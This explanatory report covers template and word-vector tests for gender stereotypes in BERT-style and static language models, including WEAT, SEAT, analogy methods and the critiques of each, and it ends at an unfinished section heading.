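# Template tests for gender stereotypes in BERT-style language models

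## What do these tests measure, and on what kind of model?

Template tests for gender stereotypes measure how strongly a language model links a profession, a trait or an activity with one gender. A researcher writes a short sentence with a gap, such as "[MASK] is a doctor", and checks whether the model rates "he" or "she" as more likely to fill it. In another version, the sentence has no gap, and the researcher compares the numbers the model uses to represent the words. Researchers did most of the founding work between 2016 and 2022, first on simple word representations and then on BERT (a language model Google introduced in 2018) and related models.

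In this report, a *gender word* is a word that denotes a gender, such as he, she, man or woman. A *test word* is the profession, trait or activity whose link with gender the researcher wants to measure. A *template* is a fixed sentence with one or more slots for such words. Published papers use other names, and use them inconsistently. In *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), which tests a Dutch BERT with sentences like "De man is een directeur" (the man is a director), "man" is the target and "directeur" the attribute. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2022), a survey and comparison of bias measures by Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, at one point calls "He" a "target attribute".

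*Co-reference* is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person, as "she" and "doctor" do in "She is a doctor". In "She called the doctor", they refer to different people. Other sentences are ambiguous. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", grammar allows "she" to be either person, and only knowledge of how offices work suggests the physician. A template like "[MASK] is a doctor" avoids this ambiguity because any pronoun that fills the gap must refer to the doctor.

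### Word vectors and cosine similarity

A language model computes with numbers, so it needs a numerical stand-in for each word. The usual stand-in is a vector, which is simply a list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, build the idea up from counting. Words that occur in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings, so one can describe a word by how often other words turn up within a few words of it. Three of their words, with counts from Wikipedia for three neighbours, look like this:

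| | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their *cosine similarity*. They multiply the entries in matching positions, add up the products, and divide the total by the lengths of both vectors. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

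cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

For "digital" and "information" the sum is 5 × 5 + 1,683 × 3,982 + 1,670 × 3,325, or 12,254,481. Dividing this by the product of the vectors' lengths, about 2,371 and 5,188, gives a cosine of 0.996. The same arithmetic gives 0.018 for "cherry" and "information". Without the division, common words would look similar to everything because their counts are larger overall. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions.

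Programs such as word2vec and GloVe replace the raw counts with shorter vectors learned from text, typically 50 to 1,000 numbers long. The individual numbers no longer have a clear meaning, but the vectors can still be compared by cosine. A stereotype test can then check whether the vector for "engineer" has a higher cosine with the vector for "he" than with the vector for "she".

These are *static word vectors*. Each word has one vector in every sentence, so "stick" has the same vector in "a stick" and in "let's stick to the plan". BERT and similar models produce *contextual vectors*, which change with the surrounding sentence. The vector for "doctor" in "She is a doctor" therefore differs from the one in "The doctor was late", and the cosine between "doctor" and "she" has no single value. Researchers have to choose a sentence before they can measure it, which is why they began using templates.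 Many of the problems with templates arise because a different sentence gives a different number.

### How a masked language model fills a blank

BERT is a *masked language model*, meaning it is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it on about 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and 800 million from a collection of books. The smaller version has 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the larger has 340 million. Their program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, and picks 15% of them at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special marker, written [MASK], replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask all of them because people who later use BERT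 for practical tasks give it ordinary text without markers, and a model trained to predict only at markers would be poorly prepared for that.

For each chosen position, the model produces a vector and uses it to compute a raw score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so the results are all positive and add up to 1. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the original token. A probability of 0.62 for that token gives a penalty of 0.48, and a probability of 0.32 gives 1.14. Over billions of words, the program adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty.

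After training, anyone can give the model a sentence with a marker in it and read off the probabilities. When Delobelle and colleagues gave the original BERT the sentence "[MASK] is a doctor", the model assigned 62% to "He" and 32% to "She", leaving about 6% for all other entries in the vocabulary.

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word fills such gaps in the training text. The 62% is therefore an estimate of roughly how often "He" would open a sentence like this in Wikipedia and a collection of books. It is not an estimate of the share of men among doctors, and the two can differ if, say, writers mention male doctors more often than female ones.

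This kind of test suits masked language models because they use the words on both sides of a gap to fill it. Most of today's chatbots are built on models that process text from left to right and predict the next token. Such a model would have to predict the first word of "[MASK] is a doctor" before processing "doctor", so the profession could not affect the result. Each [MASK] marker stands for a single vocabulary entry, which limits what a test can hide. "He" and "she" are single entries, but a rare profession may take several, which is one reason many tests hide the gender word and leave the profession visible.

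### Two facts that one number can mix

A gap of 62% to 32% may reflect a stereotype about doctors, but it could also come from a *general male preference*, a tendency to rate male words as more likely than female ones whatever the test word. Delobelle and colleagues point out that "He" commonly has a higher probability than "She" to begin with, and a model with this preference would favour "He" for doctors, nurses and zookeepers alike. A stereotype about a profession, in the ordinary sense, requires a profession-specific preference, where the model favours male words more for some professions than for others.

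Either can occur without the other. Take two imaginary models, and let each figure be the probability of "he" when "he" and "she" are the only options:

| | "[MASK] is an engineer" | "[MASK] is a nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |

Model A has a strong general male preference, which is the same for both professions. Model B has no general preference, since its figures average 50%, but it has a gap of 40 points between engineers and nurses. A researcher who tested only "engineer" would find 80% male for Model A and 70% for Model B, and would wrongly conclude that Model A held the stronger stereotype about engineers, when Model B does. Measuring only the gap between professions would also mislead, because it would show no bias in Model A even though that model makes 80% of nurses male.

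de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, gave the two facts separate names and separate scores. "Skew" is their word for the general preference and "stereotype" for the profession-specific one. They used WinoBias, a set of paired sentences about people in various occupations. In one half of the set the pronoun matches the gender that dominates the occupation in US labour statistics, and in the other half it does not. They hid the pronoun, took whichever of "he" and "she" the model rated higher, and computed how accurately the model recovered male and female pronouns in each half. The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed pronouns and false ones. Skew is the average difference between the male and female scores within each half. Stereotype is the average difference between the two halves for the same gender.

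Two extreme cases show that the scores distinguish a general preference for one gender from stereotyping, as they should. Suppose each half contains equal numbers of male and female pronouns. A model that always picks "he" then gets an F1 of 0.67 for male pronouns and 0 for female ones in each half, so its skew is 0.67 and its stereotype score is 0. A model that always follows the labour statistics gets everything right in one half and everything wrong in the other, so its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 1.

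Most of the real models favoured male pronouns, and across models the two scores had a roughly negative correlation. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off between two forms of bias. Part of the correlation may instead come from their method, which counts only which pronoun is more probable. If that is nearly always "he", the results can differ little by profession. A model that gave "he" 90% for engineers and 60% for nurses would be counted as "he" for both, hiding the 30-point difference. They checked that most predictions were far from even and dropped sentences where the two probabilities were within 0.1 of each other, but neither step recovers a difference between two confident predictions of "he".

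Scores that keep the probabilities avoid this problem but have to account for the general preference in some other way. For example, the log probability bias score compares each probability with the *prior*, which is the probability of the gender word when the researcher also hides the test word.

The template can instead contain the gender word and leave the model to supply the profession. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the documentation page for one version of BERT, gives an example. For "The woman worked as a [MASK]", the most likely word is "nurse", at 16.9%, followed by "waitress", "maid", "housekeeper" and "cook". For "The man worked as a [MASK]", the top five are "lawyer", "waiter", "cop", "detective" and "doctor", with "doctor" at 2.7%. "Nurse" must fall below that, so it is at least six times as likely after "woman" as after "man". A general preference for "he" over "she"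 cannot explain the difference, because the researcher fixes the gender. "Doctor" could be just as likely for women as for men, because it is missing from the women's top five but the fifth word there has 3.0%. "Waiter" and "waitress" are not evidence of a stereotype either, since the words themselves are gendered.

### Which masked language models are in use in 2026

Masked language models belong to a wider class, *encoders*, which turn text into vectors for other software to use, and they rarely produce text for anyone to read. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, describe the use of these models as interpretative, meaning that the system labels a text or picks something out of it. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) calls encoders "the workhorse of production NLP" (natural language processing) and lists classification, the recognition of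 names in text, the re-ranking of search results, and the production of vectors used to look up documents before a chatbot answers. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds filtering the text on which developers train larger models and scoring outputs during reinforcement learning. The main attraction of encoders is price, since one with a few hundred million parameters can process every document in a large collection at modest cost.

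Developers still train new BERT-style models. *NeoMME* (2026) names ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as updates of the BERT family, with longer inputs and more languages. Park and colleagues trained their own models on two trillion tokens, hundreds of times as much text as BERT had. A stereotype score for the 2018 BERT therefore may not hold for a successor trained on different text. Fill-in-the-blank tests also don't work on every encoder. ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 learned to detect whether another program had replaced a token, and this yes-or-no judgement doesn't produce the probabilities over a vocabulary that the tests need.

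It is harder to tell how much people still use the older models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, text encoders' share of downloads fell from 76.8% in the period up to 2022 to 32.8% in 2025. The cased version of BERT still had about 3.2 million downloads in a single month in 2026, according to its Hugging Face page. Longpre and colleagues warn against reading much into such counts, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody then uses.

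Researchers still test encoder models for gender stereotypes. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (Hossain, Haque and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT by the probabilities they give to gender words in sentences about professions, much as researchers did in 2019. The practical worry is that a stereotype in an encoder would affect a ranking or a label, leaving users no stereotyped sentence to object to. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) examined software that ranks job titles by comparing their vectors with that of a given title. For every model in the study, the ranking changed when the query switched from the masculine to the feminine form of the same title.

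## How were gender stereotypes measured in static word vectors?

Researchers tested static word vectors for gender stereotypes either by adding and subtracting vectors to solve analogies or by comparing average cosines between sets of words. Critics have since shown that some of the best-known results came more from the method than from stereotypes in the training text.

### Analogies by vector arithmetic

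Suppose each word had two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness. "Man" might be (0, 1), "woman" (0, −1), "king" (1, 1) and "queen" (1, −1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (1, −1), the vector for "queen". The arithmetic often works on real vectors too. A program computes king − man + woman and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result.

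In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tested word analogies in a public set of word2vec vectors learned from Google News articles. When "man" was paired with "computer programmer", the matching word for "woman" was "homemaker", and when "father" was paired with "doctor", the matching word for "mother" was "nurse".

In these examples, a person chose the starting profession. To search more systematically, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote a program that scores pairs of words x and y by comparing the difference between them with the difference between "she" and "he":

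score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

A high score means x differs from y in much the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so |x − y|² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y), and a distance of at most 1 means a cosine of at least 0.5. Without the limit, the best female partner for most words was "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than a random word.

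Researchers showed each of the 150 highest-scoring word pairs to ten crowd workers in the United States, who judged whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten workers rated 72 pairs as appropriate, such as queen–king and sister–brother. At least five rated 29 pairs, or 19%, as stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry, nurse–surgeon and cupcakes–pizzas. The 19% describes only the pairs the program ranked as most gendered, so it does not estimate how common stereotypes are across the vocabulary.

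### Why a single analogy is weak evidence

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual analogy programs never return a word from the question. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" therefore cannot appear, even if "doctor" is the best match. They changed the code to allow such answers and ran three well-known questions again on the Google News vectors:

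| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

Excluding the input words from the possible answers made sense for the analogies that researchers first solved with word vectors, since "king" is the wrong answer when the question is the female counterpart of "king". For professions, however, repeating the input word is arguably the unbiased answer.

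Allowing the program to return an input word doesn't make the test fair, however. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports a cosine of 0.77 between "man" and "woman" in these vectors. If both vectors are scaled to length 1, their difference is only about 0.68 long. Adding this difference to a profession equally close to both words gives a vector that has a cosine of 0.83 with the profession. Few other words come that close, so the program will usually return the starting word whether or not the vectors contain a stereotype. Getting "doctor" back is therefore weak evidence that a stereotype is absent. When Nissim and colleagues allowed input words on a standard set of analogy puzzles, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because of answers like "man is to king as woman is to king".

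Zhang and colleagues argued that the "homemaker" analogy isn't evidence of gender bias, because "man" and "woman" have similar vectors. In "a is to b as c is to …", if a and c have similar vectors, then b − a + c is close to b, and the answer will be a word similar to b. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" have a cosine similarity of 0.50, against an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words. Zhang and colleagues attribute the analogy to this similarity, which they suspect is noise because neither term is common. As a check, they tried "man is to apple as woman is to …" and got "apples". They also tried 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals or countries and capitals. Going from "man" to "woman" still produced the expected partner for 22% of all the pairs and 76% of the singular–plural pairs.

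This shows that a word can be the answer to a man–woman analogy without any gender relation to the starting word. But it doesn't fully explain "homemaker". Similarity limits the answer to words near "computer programmer", but among those the arithmetic favours words closer to "woman" than to "man", and "homemaker" is first on Bolukbasi and colleagues' list of occupations closest to "she". Similarity and gender probably both contributed, and the analogy can't separate their effects.

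Zhang and colleagues extend the criticism to the pair-scoring method, which they describe as simply returning similar words. The argument is less convincing there, because only similar pairs pass the distance limit, but the method ranks them by the direction of the difference between them. "Apple" and "apples" could pass the limit but would rank low unless their difference happened to point from "he" towards "she".

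The pair score has other weaknesses. A word paired with itself has a difference of zero and scores 0, so "doctor" again cannot be the partner of "doctor". The answer also depends on the settings. When Nissim and colleagues used this score to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to …", the original settings, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, gave "midwife". A vocabulary of 10,000 words gave "nurse", and one of 100,000 gave "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency and was therefore just outside the original vocabulary. A gynecologist's patients are women, so this answer may not concern the gender of doctors. Keeping 50,000 words but lowering the distance limit to 0.8 gave "doctors".

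Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper on racial bias in which Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered their question backwards but still found an answer that seemed to confirm the stereotype they expected, because they looked beyond the first result.

### Professions on the she–he direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues had a second method that involves no search. They multiplied each profession's vector w by the difference between "she" and "he". For vectors of length 1, this is the same as subtracting one cosine from the other:

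w · (she − he) = cos(w, she) − cos(w, he)

A positive score means the profession is closer to "she". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" had the highest scores, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" had the lowest.

Ten crowd workers then rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and researchers later reused these ratings to test BERT. The rank correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.51, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this strong, but the ratings and scores still differed a good deal. The scores agreed better across sets of vectors, with a correlation of 0.81 between the Google News vectors and a set that the GloVe program had learned from web pages. The pattern was therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one program or one collection of text.

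Counting how often a profession appears near male and female words is easier than using word vectors, but it can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "male nurse", which is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Writers often leave out what readers would assume anyway, so a simple count of such phrases would make nursing look like a male profession. A word vector depends on many surrounding words, which can partly correct for this, and the vector for "nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he".

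The result depends heavily on which two gender words the researcher picks. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some evidence of this when they collected 50 female-stereotyped and 50 male-stereotyped words from crowd workers and checked which gender word each was closer to. The closer gender word matched the stereotype for 89% of the words when the pair was "she" and "he", and for 75% when it was "female" and "male".

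Zhang and colleagues tested how much the choice of gendered word pair matters by scoring 320 professions with ten pairs, including she–he, woman–man, mother–father, gal–guy and Mary–John. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.45. Small changes to the word for a profession could also change the result. With she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female.

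Counting sign changes exaggerates the disagreement, because a profession that scores close to zero can change sign after a tiny shift. But when Zhang and colleagues switched pairs, the score also moved by at least one standard deviation, measured over about 48,000 common words, in 69% of cases. Some of the disagreement is unsurprising, because "gal" and "guy" are casual words and "Mary" and "John" are names with their own associations.

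They also scored 58 forms of personality traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in men or in women, such as "assertive" and "compassionate". Agreement with the questionnaire was 0.35 when the scores were based on the pair she–he and 0.07 when they were based on woman–man. A score for one profession from one pair of gender words is therefore weak evidence about that profession.

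### The Word Embedding Association Test

Averaging over several words makes a result depend less on any one of them. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan built a test on this principle in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair concepts. People respond much faster when they find the two concepts similar. For example, most participants pair flowers with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones.

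Caliskan and colleagues replaced response time with cosine similarity and called the result the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT ("word embedding" is another term for a word vector). Later researchers put its word lists into sentences to run it on BERT. The test needs two equally large sets of test words, X and Y, such as male- and female-dominated professions. It also needs two sets of gender words, A and B, such as male and female pronouns. The first step is to compute the association of each test word w:

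s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

If A contains the male words, a positive number means that w is closer to them. The next step is to add up the associations in each set of test words and subtract:

S = sum of s(w) over X − sum of s(w) over Y

The effect size, d, expresses the difference on a standard scale:

d = (average s(w) in X − average s(w) in Y) / standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y together

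The p-value is meant to show how easily a difference this large could arise by chance. To calculate it, a program pools the test words, divides them into two sets of equal size in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions that give an S at least as large as the original division did.

Here is the full calculation for four professions, with invented cosines. Set X is "engineer" and "mechanic", and set Y is "nurse" and "librarian".

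| | he | man | she | woman | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.38 − 0.22 = 0.16 |
| mechanic | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 − 0.40 = −0.18 |
| librarian | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06 |

The sums are 0.24 for X and −0.24 for Y, so S is 0.48. The averages are 0.12 and −0.12, which differ by 0.24. The average of all four associations is 0, and their standard deviation is the square root of (0.0256 + 0.0064 + 0.0324 + 0.0036) / 4, or 0.130. The effect size is therefore 0.24 / 0.130 = 1.84. (Some statistical software divides by 3 instead of 4 in the standard deviation, which would give 1.59.)

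Four words can be divided into two sets of two in six ways, which give values for S of 0.48, 0.20, 0.04, −0.04, −0.20 and −0.48. Only the real division reaches 0.48, so p is 1/6, or 0.17. The published formula counts only divisions that exceed the real value, which would make p zero here, but Caliskan and colleagues' description in words also counts ties.

The example has a very large effect size but a p-value too high to rule out chance, because it uses only four words. With eight words in each set, as in the gender tests below, there are 12,870 ways to divide the words into two equal sets. The effect size cannot exceed 2 if the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the full number of words. It reaches 2 only if all the words in X have one association value and all the words in Y have another.

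A male preference that is equally strong for every test word does not affect the result. If every cosine with "he" and "man" in the table were 0.10 higher, each association would rise by 0.10, and "librarian" would now lean male, at 0.04. Both averages would rise by the same amount, so S, d and p would not change. WEAT therefore measures the difference between two groups of words and cannot show whether either group leans male or female in absolute terms.

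### What the association test found

Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors learned from 840 billion tokens of web text, and took their word lists from published psychological studies. They ran three tests on gender:

| Test | Effect size, GloVe | p-value, GloVe | Effect size, word2vec | Effect size in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| male and female names; career and family words | 1.81 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
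| maths and arts words; male and female words | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| science and arts words; male and female words | 1.24 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 1.47 |

In every test the association went in the same direction as in people. Male names were closer to words like "salary" and "office", and female names to words like "wedding" and "parents". Caliskan and colleagues stress that the effect sizes in the last column are not comparable with the others. The variation in the human studies is between participants, while in WEAT it is between words, so a WEAT effect size of 1.81 doesn't mean that the vectors are more biased than people whose effect size is 0.72.

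For professions, Caliskan and colleagues computed the gender association of each of 50 occupations and compared it with the percentage of women in that occupation in 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. Like WEAT, a correlation is unaffected by a constant shift towards male words, so the vectors could place every profession closer to the male words and still produce the same result. The comparison was also a little rough, because each static vector covers a single word and they had to shorten titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer".

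If nurses are mostly women, a vector for "nurse" that is closer to "she" than to "he" partly reflects who works in the job. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical", meaning true to the world, but warn that using them in decisions about individuals, for example in software that screens résumés, could still lead to prejudiced outcomes.

### Scores that follow word frequency

Most large collections of text mention men more often than women. In the English Wikipedia of April 2021, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) report these counts in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* and ask whether this imbalance alone can produce a gender score. A *coverage effect* is a difference in scores that arises because the training text mentions one group more often than another.

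One study trained GloVe and word2vec vectors on Wikipedia. For every word that occurs at least 100 times, it computed the word's average cosine similarity to eight female words minus its average cosine similarity to eight male words, so a positive score meant that the word leaned female. Very common words tended to lean male with both programs, and rare words tended to lean female with GloVe.

Valentini and colleagues tested whether common words lean male in word vectors because they occur more in male contexts. They shuffled all the words of Wikipedia into random order and trained new vectors. Shuffling kept each word's frequency but removed any real associations between words. When they averaged the scores from five shuffles, common words still leaned male by a large margin. The likely reason is that these vectors encode how common a word is, and words of similar frequency end up with similar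 vectors. Since "he" is more frequent than "she", a very common word tends to be closer to "he".

*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) reported that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words in static vectors were more associated with men than with women, and called this direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English. Valentini and colleagues complicated this well-known finding by showing the same kind of male lean among common words in shuffled text, which has no meaning. The 77% may still partly reflect a real masculine default, but measuring its size would require subtracting the result for shuffled text.

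In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues changed the frequency of "he" by deleting random sentences containing it from Wikipedia until about 1,000,000, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" stayed above three million. Random deletion shouldn't change the kinds of sentence "he" appears in, so a sound measure should have given roughly the same scores. With GloVe, the scores changed so much that they could reverse. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" looked more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". With word2vec, the problem was mostly confined to very common words.

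Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues suggest an alternative that uses counts instead of vectors:

score(w) = log (probability of w near female words / probability of w near male words)

Each probability is relative to the total amount of text near that group of gender words, so the greater number of male words doesn't by itself affect the score. The log probability bias score for BERT applies a similar correction. On Wikipedia, the count-based score showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. However, it captures only words that occur near each other, so it cannot use synonyms, and it is vulnerable to the "male nurse" problem that led Bolukbasi and colleagues to prefer vectors.

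### Which findings hold up

These objections make the analogy test weak evidence of gender stereotypes. An answer such as "homemaker" or "nurse" gives some information about the vectors, but a researcher cannot tell how much of the answer comes from gender, from word similarity or from the exclusion of the input word. Scores for single professions are not much more reliable, since they can change sign when a different gender pair is used or a plural replaces a singular.

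The evidence is much stronger for the broader finding that groups of professions and school subjects differ in how close they are to male and female words, and that these differences broadly follow familiar stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues criticize analogies but agree that word vectors contain human biases. The three WEAT results on gender appear with both GloVe and word2vec, and the two programs' gender scores for occupations correlate at 0.88 in Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's data. Zhang and colleagues tested single gender pairs, so their results don't count directly against WEAT, which averages over eight words on each side.

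Word frequency is also unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.90 with labour statistics. It would push common words such as "teacher" and "nurse" towards the male side and rare ones such as "machinist" towards the female side, but most teachers and nurses are women and most machinists are men. Frequency could still distort WEAT results whenever one set of test words is much more common than the other. If the two sets are about equally common, frequency should shift both by a similar amount, so most of the effect will cancel out.

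More evidence comes from attempts to remove the bias. When Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from the vectors of all words that aren't gendered by definition, the share of the top 150 analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender and had a program sort their altered vectors into two clusters, without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the alteration. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

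Some of this clustering must reflect shared subject matter. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but have a good reason to be similar apart from gender. But Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three WEAT gender tests on the altered vectors, using male and female names, and all three results were still statistically significant, though the science and arts result only barely (p = 0.047).

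Gonen and Goldberg (2019) conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender, but that removing it leaves most of the association in place. They dismiss gender analogies as "party tricks" and worry more about software that learns from stereotyped words without ever using "he" or "she". In one experiment, a program learned from 1,000 vectors with the gender direction removed which words had originally leaned male or female, then classified 4,000 other words with 89% accuracy. A program that screens résumés could pick up the same pattern even if nobody gave it the applicants' gender.

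## Why do the same tests give unstable results on BERT's vectors?

A researcher who runs an association test on BERT has to choose a sentence, a vector and a way of comparing vectors, and each choice can change the score or reverse its sign. On the WEAT test of names with career and family words, published scores for the same version of BERT range from −0.74 (against the stereotype) to 1.05 (strongly in line with it).

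### From single words to neutral sentences

BERT starts with a fixed vector for every token and adds information about the token's position. The smaller version then passes the vectors through 12 layers, and each layer recalculates every token's vector from those of all the tokens in the input. By the last layer, even the full stop in "The doctor is here" has affected the vector for "doctor". Even when a word is entered alone, BERT's software adds a marker before and after it, and these markers also affect its vector. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) says the analogy task cannot be used on such models because they have no single vector per word.

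May, Wang and colleagues responded in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into several short sentences and compares the sentences' vectors. The sentences are templates meant to add as little meaning as possible. A name such as Adam goes into eight of them, including "This is Adam", "Adam is here" and "The person's name is Adam". The rest of the calculation is the same as in WEAT.

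They tested seven encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder are programs built to turn sentences into vectors, and ELMo, GPT and BERT are language models. For BERT, they used the larger version and took the final vector of the opening marker, known as CLS, which BERT's developers had proposed as a summary of the whole input. These are the effect sizes for names and careers:

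| Encoder | Words alone | Neutral templates |
|---|---|---|
| averaged GloVe vectors | 1.81 | 1.74 |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69 |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BERT | 0.21 | 0.08 |

On the neutral templates, the first four encoders had statistically significant scores even after correction for multiple tests, but the three language models did not. The method could detect some associations in BERT, since it gave a significant score of 0.62 for flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Taken at face value, the table suggests that the newer models had largely lost the gender association found in static vectors.

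For ELMo, that conclusion came from a programming error that doesn't affect BERT. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, found that the original code gave ELMo each sentence as one string instead of a list of words, so ELMo processed single letters. Fixing the error changed ELMo's score for names and careers from −0.38 to 1.38.

May and colleagues already distrusted their results, partly because two WEAT tests that ought to agree did not. The maths and arts test and the science and arts test concern the same familiar division between school subjects, and their word sets are the same size. With averaged GloVe vectors, the sentence versions of both tests gave a p-value of 10⁻⁵, the smallest their program could produce. With BERT, the p-value was 10⁻⁵ for maths and 0.14 for science. GPT showed the opposite pattern, with 0.89 for maths and 10⁻⁴ for science. Taken at face value, these results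 would mean that BERT links maths but not science with men, and that GPT does the reverse.

The very small p-values also call for caution. For averaged GloVe vectors, the p-value for maths was 0.016 with single words and 10⁻⁵ with templates, even though averaging in the static vectors for "this" and "is" cannot add information about gender. The templates did turn eight words into a much larger set of sentences, and the calculation treats each sentence as separate evidence even when several contain the same word. This probably explains why May and colleagues found significant results more often with sentences than with single words, although the effect sizes tended to be smaller.

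### Sentences about engineers

With sentences, researchers can also test stereotypes that depend on a situation. May and colleagues tested a *double bind*, a pair of expectations that a person cannot meet at once. In a 2004 experiment by Heilman and colleagues, people rated women in a male-dominated job as less likable than similar men when the women had clearly succeeded, and as less competent when their success was uncertain.

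May and colleagues tested the judgement of competence by comparing sentences such as "John is an engineer" and "Amy is an engineer" with "The engineer is competent" and "The engineer is incompetent". For likability, they described the engineer as having "superior technical skills" and used words such as "agreeable" and "abrasive". They called these sentences "unbleached" because the context is supposed to matter. As controls, they tested the same names and adjectives as single words and in neutral templates. If women seemed less competent in the controls too, the association would not depend on the engineering job.

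BERT's competence score was −0.81 with single words, 0.39 with neutral templates and 1.17 with the engineer sentences, where a positive score means that men are associated with competence. Its likability scores were −0.55, −0.35 and 0.99. Both increases fit the double bind, but the evidence is weak. Only the 1.17 was significant, and it was no longer significant after the correction for multiple tests. The controls also differ from the engineer sentences in more than the job, because the word "engineer" appears in both the sentences with names and those with adjectives, which could itself change the cosines. Sentences with "nurse" in place of "engineer" would have been a closer control. The only competence results that remained significant came from the neutral templates on some of the older encoders, where women were associated with incompetence whatever the context.

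May and colleagues warn that their test can show that a bias is present but not that it is absent. All these models learned from ordinary text without any step to control bias, so a low score more likely means the test missed a bias. They also advise against measuring a model's bias by the number of significant results or the average effect size. Even a positive result may hold only for the words and sentences tested. They suggest that the results may be erratic because the templates are not neutral or because cosine similarity is a poor way to compare these vectors.

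### Are neutral templates neutral?

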